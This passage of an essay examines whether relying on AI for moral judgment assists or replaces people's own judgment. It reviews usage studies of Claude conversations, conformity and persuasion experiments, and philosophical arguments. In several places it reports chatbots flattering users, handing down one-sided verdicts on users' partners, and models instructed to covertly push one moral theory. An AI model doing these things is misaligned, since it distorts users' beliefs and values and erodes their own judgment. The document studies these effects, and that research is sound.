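- It should find out how many of the ten replies she would judge correctly without any label. A reviewer who can't recognise the mistakes unaided needs training in the guide, and her low score says little about how she responds to the machine.
- It should have her reread some letters without the machine's labels, because people change a few verdicts on any second reading.
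- It should use more than ten planted errors if it can. By the usual 95% standard, a reviewer who catches 9 of 10 could have a true detection rate as low as about 56%, and one who catches 1 of 10 could have a rate as high as about 45%.

Even if the reviewer rejects every planted mistake, she might still defer to the machine whenever she is unsure. The planted mistakes have to be clear enough for the hospital to be sure of them, but the 18 changes came in letters on which she and the machine had disagreed, and many of those were probably close calls.

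The larger problem is that planting a wrong recommendation requires agreement on which answers are wrong. The guide provided this by fixing a conception of empathy and a criterion for it. If the hospital withdrew the guide and just asked which replies are empathic, it could still plant some errors, such as labelling a letter that insults a patient "empathic". But the machine might label the ward manager's dry, accurate explanation of why nobody rang the family "not empathic". That label is a mistake if empathy means understanding what the family went through, but not if it means sharing their distress. A reviewer who accepts the label might be rubber-stamping or might hold the second conception, so the test would mostly show whether she agrees with the person who designed it.

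In the junior doctor's case, the hospital could plant a false fact, such as that she reported her colleague anonymously, and see whether the panel notices her signature on the report. That would test whether the panel members had read the file. But the conclusion that she lacked integrity because she still felt torn could not serve as a planted error, since some philosophers would defend it and others would reject it. Planted errors can therefore test how people apply agreed criteria, but they do little to test how people choose a conception or weigh one value against another.

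For those steps, the hospital could instead give half of a group of reviewers the doctor's file with a well-argued recommendation that she acted with integrity, and the other half the same file with an equally well-argued recommendation that she did not. If nearly everyone in both groups agrees with the recommendation they received, the machine's output has determined the verdicts, and the hospital can see this without knowing which verdict is right. This would not prove that the reviewers stopped thinking, because in a close case a careful person might find either argument convincing when it is the only one she reads. The hospital could then show each reviewer the opposing argument and ask her to answer it in her own words.

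## How people use machine advice on moral questions

Most people who ask a machine about right and wrong do so alone, and few outsiders besides the company that runs the machine can see the conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values.

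### Judgments that fit a person's own values

Sharma and colleagues consider a value judgment a person's own if it is authentic, meaning that it fits her values. By values they mean deep principles that guide her across many situations, not passing preferences. They think people have to discover these values for themselves, so a machine that substitutes its own values for the user's may disempower her even if its values are good.

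In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She knows that the forest matters ecologically, but a conversation with a machine pushes her, without her noticing, to put economic needs first. She still has the facts right, but her judgment no longer expresses what she cares about. The same would be true if she cared most about jobs and the machine had pushed her towards saving the forest.

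On this view, deference is not disempowering in itself. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority over them. Deference becomes a problem only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that conflict with the person's values.

This differs from the philosophical case against moral deference, which is about whether a person understands the reasons for her judgment. Suppose the junior doctor cares most about honesty with patients, and a machine tells her to inform the patient about the misread scan. If she obeys without thinking, her judgment is authentic, although she may not be able to explain it. Now suppose the machine gives her a careful argument for loyalty to colleagues. She understands every step and accepts the conclusion, but her judgment isn't authentic, because she realises years later that loyalty was never what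 she cared about.

Authenticity covers something that a test of understanding leaves out, but it is hard to apply when people ask for advice because they don't know what they value. The doctor values integrity, but she could describe either keeping her promise or telling the patient as acting with integrity. A good argument can also change someone's values, so an observer needs a way to distinguish learning from distortion. Sharma and colleagues look for signs such as later regret. But the doctor might regret telling the patient only because her colleagues stopped speaking to her, which would not show that she had betrayed her values.

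### What the conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion rather than distortion itself, because a transcript rarely reveals a user's deepest values. For value judgments, they rated how far the user left moral questions to the machine. They illustrate the two highest levels with things a user might say, and the examples for the two lowest levels are invented.

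| Potential | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The machine helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives | The doctor asks for help working out why the promise bothers her |
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for the machine's opinion on values but keeps authority over the decision | The doctor asks once what it thinks of people who break promises, then makes up her own mind |
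| Moderate | The user regularly asks for value judgments, and the machine becomes the arbiter of right and wrong | "tell me if I'm a good person" |
| Severe | The user systematically outsources moral judgment | "I only trust your ethical guidance" |

The researchers used similar scales for beliefs and actions. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgments was rarer but still above one in 10,000, or between about 150 and 1,100 conversations in the sample. At that rate, if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, at least 10,000 would reach the severe level for value judgments.

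The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with about 5% for healthcare and wellness and for society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations, so the overall average is a poor estimate of the rate among people who ask about their marriages.

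Sharma and colleagues grouped 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments to find common patterns. Users nearly always asked for the verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and they rarely pushed back. The machine's answers most often included a judgment of somebody's character. They also included instructions for the user, verdicts on whether actions were right or wrong, and claims about what people deserved. In the severe cases, the answers described users' partners as "manipulative", "abusive" or "cowardly", and in some disputes they divided the blame by percentage.

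Words like "cowardly" are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. A user who accepts such a word may therefore also accept a description of events that the user's partner would dispute, and the machine usually has only one side's account of the quarrel.

The scale used by Sharma and colleagues measures how much moral judgment a user hands over, not how good the advice is, so a high rating doesn't mean the machine was wrong. A woman whose partner hits her may ask repeatedly whether this is abuse. A clear "yes" would be correct, and might help her more than an invitation to explore her values. Sharma and colleagues accept that safety should come before empowerment when someone is in acute crisis.

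They also found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of the December conversations and of actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that the machine wrote for them, usually to partners or relatives, and then returned to say things like "it wasn't me". They detected no actual distortion of value judgments, but they could only detect it if the user expressed regret or something similar in the same conversation. A person who doesn't notice that her values have shifted is unlikely to express regret about it, so this result is weak evidence that such shifts are rare.

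### How far to trust the figures

One Claude model filtered out those of these conversations that had no apparent relevance, and another rated the rest. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. But the scale has only four levels, so a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The check therefore doesn't show how well the model distinguishes mild from moderate cases, and the 8% figure depends on that distinction.

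Estimates of rare events are also sensitive to small errors. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false cases in a sample of this size, which could be most of the severe cases it reported. Other errors would make the figures too low. The filter missed at least a tenth of the relevant conversations, and the researchers looked at each conversation separately, so someone who asks for a moral verdict each day in a new chat would look like an occasional user.

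The data come from Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked when they wrote the paper, including Sharma, who carried out the analysis. The company has an interest in low figures, and outsiders cannot check the conversations, although the researchers published their rating instructions so that others could apply them elsewhere. They did report findings that are awkward for Anthropic. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. The models changed during that time, as did the people who chose to give ratings, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles.

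### Approval and flattery

In the same set, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than to conversations in general, and this was true of all three distortions. Approval was well below average where there were signs that a value judgment or action had actually been distorted, partly because expressions of regret were counted among those signs. Approval stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they still believed it.

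People may like getting a clear answer, sometimes with good reason. The ratings don't show what the same users would have thought of a more cautious response. They are also a poor guide to whether a conversation served someone's values, which matters because companies train their models on people's preferences.

Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, a program that scores responses during training by how good people would find them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a model to take over a user's judgment, and generated 32 responses to each. Picking the highest-scoring responses did not much change the share of disempowering responses.

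The Claude model that rated responses as disempowering or not in this test sometimes rated two responses with the same advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Training models on such ratings could lead them to give the same verdicts more politely, and a user who trusts the machine would probably follow the advice either way.

Flattery seems to make personal conflicts worse. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment on real conflicts by Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that people became less willing to repair a relationship after talking to a model that flattered them. If the junior doctor asks such a model whether she treated her colleague fairly, she might read that she was brave and that he had only himself to blame. She might like that answer and never ask whether she should have warned him before reporting him. Flattery is harder to notice than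 a verdict that contradicts her, because the judgment would agree with what she already wanted to think and so feel like her own.

People also don't necessarily benefit from the advice they follow. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, that found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being.

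### Machine advice with and without reasons

Experiments, unlike usage data, can show what people would have decided without the machine. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity studies, in which a person hears several others give the same wrong answer before giving her own, in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. The researchers, who work at the Russian bank Sberbank, gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, mostly about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In 12 of them, participants heard answers that went against the usual moral opinion.

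One group heard the answers from six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call. A second group heard them from what they believed was an AI system. A third heard the same system add a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. A control group answered alone. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a synthetic voice, which an assistant played at the right moments.

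Participants moved further towards the AI's answers when it gave reasons. The average distance between their answers and the reference answers was 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the human majority. The two AI groups differed by 0.80 standard deviations, which is large by the usual convention. The AI with reasons and the human majority differed by 0.22 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

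Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that gives reasons is about as influential as a human majority. That goes too far, because with around 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. They are also unclear about their main measure, the distance between participants' answers and a set of reference answers. They say the reference answers came from the control group, but the scripted answers were supposed to contradict the control group's. If the reference answers did come from the control group, a smaller distance would mean less conformity and the result would be reversed. The researchers presumably measured the distance from the scripted answers, but another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the numbers.

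Participants answered aloud and also on a private form. In the group that heard the human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, so many people had only pretended to agree. The figure was 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that did not. People who agreed with the AI seem to have meant it, at least at the time. Venerina and colleagues suggest that this influence may last, but they did not test the participants again.

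In interviews, people who had heard the AI's reasons tended to describe it as a guide and still felt that they had made the decision. One said the AI had made the position clearer but "the authorship was mine". That may be true, but people's sense that a judgment is their own is weak evidence that it is. Venerina and colleagues also cite earlier work by Krügel and colleagues, who found that people followed ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated how much it had influenced them.

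Reasons are meant to help users judge for themselves, so their effect is unsurprising. The participants may have weighed the justifications and found them good, or they may have felt reassured because the machine sounded knowledgeable about philosophy. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a group that hears statements that sound equally knowledgeable but are irrelevant to the case. If those statements worked just as well, the participants were not responding to the reasons.

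### Models that argue for one moral theory

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations with a real language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version of the model to argue from deontology, the view that morality consists in following rules such as the rule against harming innocent people. They instructed the other to argue from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone.

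They measured people's moral inclinations with 20 dilemmas. In ten, harming someone would produce a better outcome overall, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten, the harm would not be worth it, so both theories reject it. The standard method calculates two scores from the share of harmful acts that a person rejects in each set. If *a* is the share she rejects when the harm isn't worth it and *b* is the share she rejects when it is, then

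utilitarian score = *a* − *b*

deontological score = *b* / (1 − utilitarian score).

For example, someone who rejects nine of the ten pointless harms and six of the ten useful ones has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, because the outcome changed her answer in three cases out of ten. Her deontological score is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. Separate scores matter because a person can care about both rules and consequences, and either concern can change without the other.

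In the first study, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models before answering again. They each exchanged about 50 messages with it, or two or three per dilemma. Two weeks after that, they answered alone once more.

The conversations moved people towards the theory their model argued for. The two groups were practically the same beforehand, but immediately afterwards they differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their deontological scores and 0.98 in their utilitarian scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.90 means the average person who had talked to the deontological model scored higher on deontology than about 82% of those who had talked to the utilitarian one.

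Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call this slight decay, but the deontological gap had shrunk by about two fifths. They also take the lasting effect as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. That is plausible, but participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, and some may have remembered what they decided with the model. New dilemmas would have been a better test, because someone who understands a moral argument should be able to apply it to a case they haven't discussed.

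The second study had 274 American participants and included a control group that never talked to a model. Compared with this group, people who used the deontological model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontology and 0.75 lower on utilitarianism. Those who used the utilitarian model scored 0.67 higher on utilitarianism, but their deontology scores did not differ significantly from the control group's.

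Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion on 11 proposed policies that the conversations had not covered, including mandatory vaccination, legal euthanasia and limits on gun ownership. Lyu and colleagues found that the rise in deontological scores was associated with a lower intention to vote for all 11 policies, which do not all belong to one political side. The researchers suggest that people who worry more about breaking moral rules become wary of supporting any change. The rise in utilitarian scores showed no such association, perhaps because people disagree about what a policy's consequences would be.

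The evidence is weaker for the policies than for the dilemmas. The estimates cover only the part of the effect that passes through the deontological scores, so they don't show that the group as a whole became more opposed to each policy. Participants also gave their opinions in the same session, and the researchers did not check whether those opinions lasted.

Still, the first study comes close to the test in which two halves of a group of reviewers get opposite recommendations. The model people were randomly assigned to made a large difference to what they thought was right, even though they made the final judgment themselves. Their judgments may still have been their own. A philosophy student may also change her mind after an afternoon with a persuasive utilitarian teacher, and nobody would say that the teacher had replaced her judgment. But a company's instructions to a model can reach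 millions of people, far more than a teacher's class, and those people may not know that the model's advice favours a particular moral theory. Lyu and colleagues call this risk "covert moral engineering".

Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to argue for one theory in every conversation, so their influence may be smaller or less consistent. The researchers also used GPT-4o, an older model, and paid participants to discuss every dilemma. People facing their own dilemmas might ask more questions, or might be in more of a hurry for an answer.

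### Whether sound decisions add up to a loss

The legal scholar Thomas A. Smith considers machine advice that is reliably better than a person's own judgment, which is harder to object to than advice that is flattering, one-sided or wrong. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), he accepts that deferring to such advice is often rational, but argues that doing so throughout a career may erode the abilities people need to control machines in any meaningful way.

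Suppose the doctor would judge seven out of ten difficult conflicts correctly and the machine nine, so she sensibly defers. After ten years with little practice, she might judge only five out of ten correctly. She would then have even more reason to defer, and would be less likely to notice the one case in ten that the machine gets wrong. Yet she could not point to any particular decision she should have made differently.

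This is why Smith thinks Kant's account of immaturity doesn't fit the doctor. Kant blamed people's dependence on others partly on a lack of courage to use their own understanding. The doctor hasn't been cowardly, so telling her to be braver wouldn't help.

Smith adds that institutions can speed up the loss by requiring a justification only from people who depart from a recommendation. If the hospital's panel members can accept the machine's verdict with a signature but must write a page to reject it, they have a reason to accept it that has nothing to do with the doctor's conduct. The hospital could partly fix this by asking for the same short explanation in both cases.

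Smith also distinguishes between people who decide for themselves and officials who decide for others. People can choose how much they value taking part in decisions about their own affairs, but a judge can't make that choice for a litigant, who has a claim to a decision from someone answerable for it. Smith therefore thinks a judge may use a machine's analysis but must adopt it as her own rather than merely sign it.

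The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman draw on Aristotle to raise a similar worry. Yang (2026) explains their argument in *Against Moral Deference*, a reply to them in *Dianoia*, Boston College's undergraduate philosophy journal. Aristotle thought that people acquire practical wisdom, or phronesis, by repeatedly making judgments about particular situations. A manager learns to be fair in hiring partly by deciding whom to hire. If software takes over hiring, lending and the allocation of resources, people have fewer chances to practise making these judgments.

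Eisikovits and Feldman predict that people who judge less will become worse at judging. They also claim that exercising practical wisdom is part of a good human life, not just a way to get good decisions. If they are right about this, people lose something as soon as they stop judging, even if their abilities never decline. Someone who doesn't share Aristotle's view of a good life can reject the second claim and still worry about the prediction.

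Yang argues that people will have good reason to stay involved in moral decisions, even if machines could choose their own ethical standards. Aristotle requires that a responsible agent control its action and know what it is doing. Yang thinks such machines might meet the first requirement but doubts they could meet the second, because seeing what matters morally depends partly on feelings such as fear, shame and pity. If the machines could not be responsible, people would still have to be, and Yang thinks this would push them to examine the machines' advice rather than simply accept it.

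On this view, machines could even strengthen practical wisdom. An ethics committee that allocates organs could let a machine compile the medical data and spend its own time considering whether length of life matters more than quality of life. When the machine's answer differed from the committee's, the members would have to work out which was right, and they would learn something either way.

Yang also argues that errors accumulate, so people shouldn't let machines decide alone. A machine that is right 95% of the time would make five successive judgments without error only about 77% of the time, and ten only about 60% of the time. The arithmetic is correct if the errors are independent and no later step corrects an earlier one. But human errors accumulate in the same way, so this is a reason to prefer people only if they are more accurate at each step or can catch the machine's mistakes.

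The main weakness in Yang's reply is that responsibility can encourage deference too. A doctor who must answer for a bad outcome and knows the machine is usually right may feel safer following it. In Smith's case, a conscientious person defers because she cares about getting the decision right. Yang's incentive works better against laziness than against this kind of reasoning.

Usage data also show that having to live with the result of a decision doesn't always keep people involved in making it. People bear most of the consequences of how they treat their partners, yet some users of Claude sent messages it had written unchanged, and regretted it. Sharma and colleagues selected these conversations because the users had handed over so much, so we can't tell from them how common this is.

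Yang admits that people can become passive when a machine makes it easy, and that practical wisdom may need routine practice as well as the occasional hard disagreement. He trusts education and regulation to protect children, and expects adults to stay engaged because they remain responsible. His suggestion that people learn from disagreeing with the machine is more promising, but they need to form a view before they see the machine's. The hospital's panel could write down its own verdict on the doctor first, since otherwise its members may never discover that they disagreed with the machine.

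### What researchers have measured so far

The experiments measured how far people's moral answers moved after advice, and in one case whether the change lasted two weeks. The usage study measured how often certain patterns appeared in single conversations. Smith, Eisikovits and Feldman predict that people will become worse at moral judgment, but none of these studies measured that. The rise in flagged conversations during 2025 is not evidence of such a decline, because the researchers did not follow the same users over time.

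A person's moral views can change without any loss of ability. Someone who became more utilitarian after talking to GPT-4o may reason just as well as before. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if a person needs it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to her or to act on her values. Few people who use satellite navigation need to steer by the stars, so losing that skill usually wouldn't count. Moral judgment seems much closer to being a skill people need for those purposes. That suggests losing it could be disempowering, but it isn't evidence that anyone is losing it.

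To test the prediction, researchers would have to follow people for years. A group of hospitals could randomly assign newly qualified doctors to get machine advice on ethical problems either straight away or only after writing down their own view. Two years later, all the doctors would judge new cases without help. The researchers could ask them to explain their judgments, answer the best objection and say which changes in the facts would change their minds, since counting correct verdicts wouldn't be enough when the cases involve contested values.

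Such a study might find that the doctors who got advice straight away lost some of these abilities but, with the machine's help, made better decisions during the two years. Smith expects the benefits of human judgment to become harder to measure as machines improve. A hospital that judged its decisions only by their outcomes would then see little reason to let its doctors practise using their own judgment.

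## Objections to any line between assisting and replacing

A hospital that wants its doctors to keep using their own judgment has to be able to tell when they are using it. This assumes a principled difference between a machine that assists a person's judgment and one that replaces it. There are four reasons to doubt that this difference exists: help comes in degrees, even help with the facts involves evaluation, tools may be part of their user's mind, and people have always relied on one another for moral advice.

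### Help comes in degrees

Suppose a manager writes verdicts on the hospital's replies to complaints, and her software does slightly more of the work each week. At first it corrects her spelling. Later it suggests words, then sentences, then paragraphs, until it writes the entire verdict and she signs it. In no single week does it seem to go from assisting her to replacing her. Someone might argue:

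1. Software that corrects her spelling assists her judgment.
2. If some amount of help assists her judgment, slightly more help also assists it.
3. So software that writes the entire verdict assists her judgment.

The argument that a little more help never turns assisting into replacing must be flawed, because it also works in reverse. If software that writes a judge's entire verdict replaces her judgment, and slightly less help never makes a difference, then a spellchecker replaces it too. Philosophers have known this kind of puzzle since antiquity. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet three grains are not a heap, and hardly anyone concludes from this that there are no heaps.

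A blurred boundary can therefore have clear cases on either side. In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) accept that in intermediate cases there may be no definite answer to whether someone holds a belief, but they think the central cases are clear.

The distinction between assisting and replacing doesn't help a hospital much if most of its everyday uses of language models fall somewhere in between. The hospital could still set a threshold, as countries do when they let people vote at 18, even though judgment doesn't suddenly improve at that age. For example, it could require a manager to write down her own verdict before reading the model's. She could comply by writing a single word, but most managers would probably think a little first.

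The amount of help is also a poor guide to whether it replaces a judgment. One manager might dictate her reasons and have the software turn them into a thousand polished words, and the judgment would still be entirely hers. Another might ask for a one-word answer and adopt it in place of her own judgment. These cases differ in several ways, so nobody can rank them on a single scale from less help to more.

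### Facts that a machine has already selected

The daughter whose father lay in a corridor for nine hours might have written three pages. A machine summarises them to save the manager time: the father waited nine hours, his condition worsened, the family heard nothing and the daughter wants an apology. The summary is accurate, but it leaves out a remark she recorded on the second page. When she arrived, someone on the ward told her "at his age, these things happen".

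The hospital's reply apologises warmly for the wait and the silence but doesn't mention the remark. A manager who has read only a summary of the letter that omits the remark will probably call the reply empathic. If she had read the letter itself, she might have said that the reply ignored an insult. Although the machine only prepared the material and the manager gave the verdict, the omission largely determined that verdict.

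Philosophers who study moral perception, or how people notice what matters morally in a situation, have long thought that judgment begins before deliberation. Lawrence Blum points out in *Moral perception and particularity* (1994) that someone can have good principles and reason impartially but still go wrong because she doesn't see what matters. *Mistakes We Make* (2002), a doctoral dissertation, divides moral judgment into recognition, deliberation and decision, and examines failures of recognition. A standard example, which appears in *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension*, is a subway passenger who sees that a woman with heavy bags needs a seat. Another passenger might see the woman and her bags but never consider whether to stand up.

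The philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch goes further in The Yale Review's *The Idea of Perfection*. She imagines a mother, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M always behaves beautifully towards her daughter-in-law, D, but privately finds her vulgar and undignified. M admits to herself that she may be snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. Over time she comes to see D as refreshingly simple and spontaneous. Neither D nor M's behaviour has changed, but Murdoch thinks M has done something morally important.

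M's new view consists largely of new thick words. Murdoch thinks people build up such views continually, through small acts of attention, and that these views largely determine what they do. "I can only choose within the world I can see," she writes, so by the time of an important choice "most of the business of choosing is already over". A summary that calls the daughter "demanding" rather than "persistent" may therefore settle much of the manager's choice in advance.

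Murdoch gives a reason not to conclude, as some people would, that all help with the facts is more than assistance. She thinks that people who pay their bills are usually just doing what anyone would do for ordinary public reasons. A summary of a complaint about a parking charge is unlikely to hide anything that only careful attention would reveal. Summaries also differ in whether their omissions change the verdict. The hospital could test this by giving one panel the summary as it stands and another the summary with the missing line restored. If the panels reach different verdicts, whoever or whatever left out the line had a large part in the decision.

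It also matters whether the manager can recover what the summary left out. M could look again because she could observe D or think back over what she knew of her. A manager can look again only if she has the letter, the time to read it and some reason to suspect that she should. The hospital could have her read a random sample of letters in full. If summaries omit a decisive line in 5% of cases, a sample of 60 letters has about a 95% chance of including at least one such case. She would then know that the hospital had a problem, but if there were 2,000 letters, she would still not have found most of the roughly 100 affected. She should also read each letter before its summary, since the summary could affect what she notices.

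A machine can also direct someone's attention to what she has missed. Murdoch says that M could not have changed her view of D in conversation with another person, because the effort was so much her own. That seems too strict, since a friend could have asked M whether she was being a snob, and M would still have had to look again for herself. A program that prompted the manager to check whether she had noticed the remark on page two would help her in the same way.

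This objection rules out one popular line, which leaves facts to machines and values to people. It also poses a problem for laws that exempt "preparatory" tasks. But a person who can check how a machine has presented a case is in a very different position from one who can't.

### Tools that may be part of the mind

Clark and Chalmers argue that thinking can extend beyond the head. In the video game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees in one's head takes about a second, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about three tenths of a second. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to position it. Clark and Chalmers hold that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head still counts when part of it happens on a screen.

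Clark and Chalmers then extend this argument to beliefs, which Gertler regards as the more contentious step. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers think Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she searched her memory.

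If a language model can be part of the junior doctor's mind, as the notebook is part of Otto's, then nothing outside her replaces her judgment when she relies on it. We don't usually say that Inga's memory replaces her judgment about where to go.

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
- He can get the information without difficulty.
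- He automatically endorses what he finds.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

A doctor who consults a chatbot about every dilemma could meet the first two conditions. She would meet the third if she accepted whatever it told her, which is what critics of moral deference worry about. But she fails the fourth, because she hasn't previously endorsed a verdict that the model has just produced. Clark and Chalmers aren't sure that the fourth condition is necessary for belief, and they leave open whether Otto would believe something that another person had secretly written in his notebook.

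That question is more pressing for a language model, because the company that runs it can change it at any time. Otto normally writes the entries in his notebook himself and can cross them out. The doctor might ask the same question about promises in March and in May and get different answers because the company has updated the model or its instructions. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, treating the model as part of the doctor's mind gives her stronger grounds to object when the company changes the model without telling her.

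Asking who controls a tool and who can change it also helps with harder cases. Suppose another doctor has kept a journal of difficult cases for twenty years, and a program on her own computer finds entries relevant to a new one. She wrote the entries, can correct them and would know if they changed. This is close to Otto's notebook, and it would be odd to say the program had replaced her judgment. It would be less odd to say so if the program used the journal to compose a new verdict in her style. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) call hybrid work of this kind "midtended" and place it between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend into outside tools.

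Even if a person and a machine form one system, either could be at its centre. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that the human organism usually remains the core of extended thinking and its most active part. The article then challenges this view and proposes that people can also serve as extensions of machines. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* also discusses this arrangement. A manager who approves 200 of the software's labels an hour might be an example. The software does nearly all the work and she supplies only the clicks, so calling them one mind would not make the judgment hers.

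Clark's recent work on generative AI also shows that relying on an outside resource is not enough to make it part of a thinking system. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) connected a GPT model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications and called the result Digital Andy. Because the model's answers depended on the database, they asked whether it was an extended system, and concluded that it wasn't. Their question was about the model rather than its users, but anyone who claims that a chatbot is part of a user's mind should also have to show more than that the user relies on it.

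People who accept the extended mind thesis can still distinguish assistance from substitution. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts* (Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias, 2025) examines education from this perspective and warns that generative AI is likely to substitute for some of students' own cognitive activity. An official who insists that the software is part of her mind would also have to answer for its mistakes as her own, and she couldn't blame the supplier for them.

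### Friends, clergy and committees

People relied on one another for moral judgments long before they could ask machines. Catholics take hard questions to a priest, hospitals have ethics committees, and most people have a friend they phone before they send an angry message. Clark and Chalmers even think that one person's beliefs can be partly in another person's head. They quote a newspaper report about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names, and his wife Nell, who almost always did. If this kind of reliance is an ordinary part of moral life, objecting to it only when the adviser is a machine can seem arbitrary.

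But people can replace one another's judgment too. A man who always does what his priest tells him, without asking why, has given up his judgment as completely as if he had obeyed a chatbot. So has a committee member who votes with the chair without reading the file. There may still be a line between assisting and replacing judgment, since the long history of human advice shows only that the line does not separate human advisers from machines.

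Machines could still be more likely than friends to replace a person's judgment. If the junior doctor calls three nights in a row about her promise, her friend will eventually get tired of it and tell her to make up her mind, whereas a chatbot will keep answering however often she asks. A friend may also know the colleague, and may ask next week what the doctor did and why. If the advice was bad, the doctor can reproach her friend, who may feel guilty and be more careful next time.

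People also usually know something about where human advice comes from. Someone who consults a priest expects a religious answer and can allow for it. Users of a chatbot can't see most of what shaped its answer. Its mistakes can also reach everyone who consults it, as with courts that all use one model, and asking again in a new chat provides little independent check.

Other differences favour the chatbot. Unlike many friends, it doesn't gossip, though the company that runs it may store the conversation. It has no old grudge against the doctor's colleague. Some people have nobody to ask, and others, such as a teenager who doubts his parents' religion, have only people who would punish them for asking. Designers could also reduce some of the chatbot's disadvantages. If a user asks the same question several times, it could ask what is stopping her from deciding, or suggest someone who knows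 both sides.

### Hard choices and the power to commit oneself

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, asks which choices people should delegate at all, partly because she rejects an absolute line between assisting and replacing. In *Human in the Loop!*, she distinguishes machines that inform a decision, as a calculator helps someone work out a tip, from machines that make it. Some technologists want to allow only the first kind. Chang thinks that no government could enforce a ban on the second kind worldwide, and that it would come too late, since algorithms already choose what news people read and who qualifies for a mortgage. She would rather make decision-making machines safe and useful.

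It isn't obvious how to pick the choices that people should keep. In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) thinks what matters is whether there is a best answer to find, and he rejects two simple tests. High stakes can't be the test, because people already let machines trade stocks and drive cars. Whether a choice is personal can't be the test either, because if a machine could identify the best job for someone, it would be absurd to ignore the answer merely because the question was personal.

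Chang argues that there often isn't a best option. An interview with her, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), gives the example of choosing between becoming a commercial lawyer and becoming a philosopher. Each career is better in some ways, but neither is better overall, and they aren't equally good either. Chang calls such options "on a par" and choices between them "hard choices". These choices may not be painful, and more information wouldn't settle them.

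To see why the options aren't equal, consider Kozlovski's choice between working as an accountant, which is more secure, and as a musician, which is more satisfying. Suppose neither job seems better overall.

1. Now add $500 a year to the accountant's salary. This job is better than the original accounting job.
2. If the original two jobs were exactly equal, the improved accounting job would have to be better than the musician's job.
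3. But it need not be. An extra $500 may do nothing to settle a choice between security and art.
4. So the original jobs were not equal.

Many AI systems cannot represent this result. Goodman argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that hard choices reveal the limits of models in which a utility function governs choice. Such a function gives each option a number, so for any two options, either one scores higher or they tie. The *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI reports Chang's criticism of how designers usually handle trade-offs. An employer might use similarity to successful employees as a proxy for the right mix of productivity and reliability, or weight each quality and adjust the weights until the results look acceptable. Both methods assume that there is always a correct rate for trading one quality against another.

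Designers can partly address this problem by using a range of weights. Suppose an accounting job scores 8 for security and 3 for art, and a musician's job scores 3 and 8. Suppose also that any weight for security between 40% and 60% is reasonable, with the rest for art. At 40%, the accounting job scores 5 overall and the musician's job 6. At 60%, the accounting job scores 6 and the musician's job 5. Raising the accounting job's security score to 8.1 makes it better than the original accounting job at all of these weights, but it still scores lower than the musician's job at 40%. A program could decide only when one option scores highest at every reasonable weight, and refer the other cases to a person.

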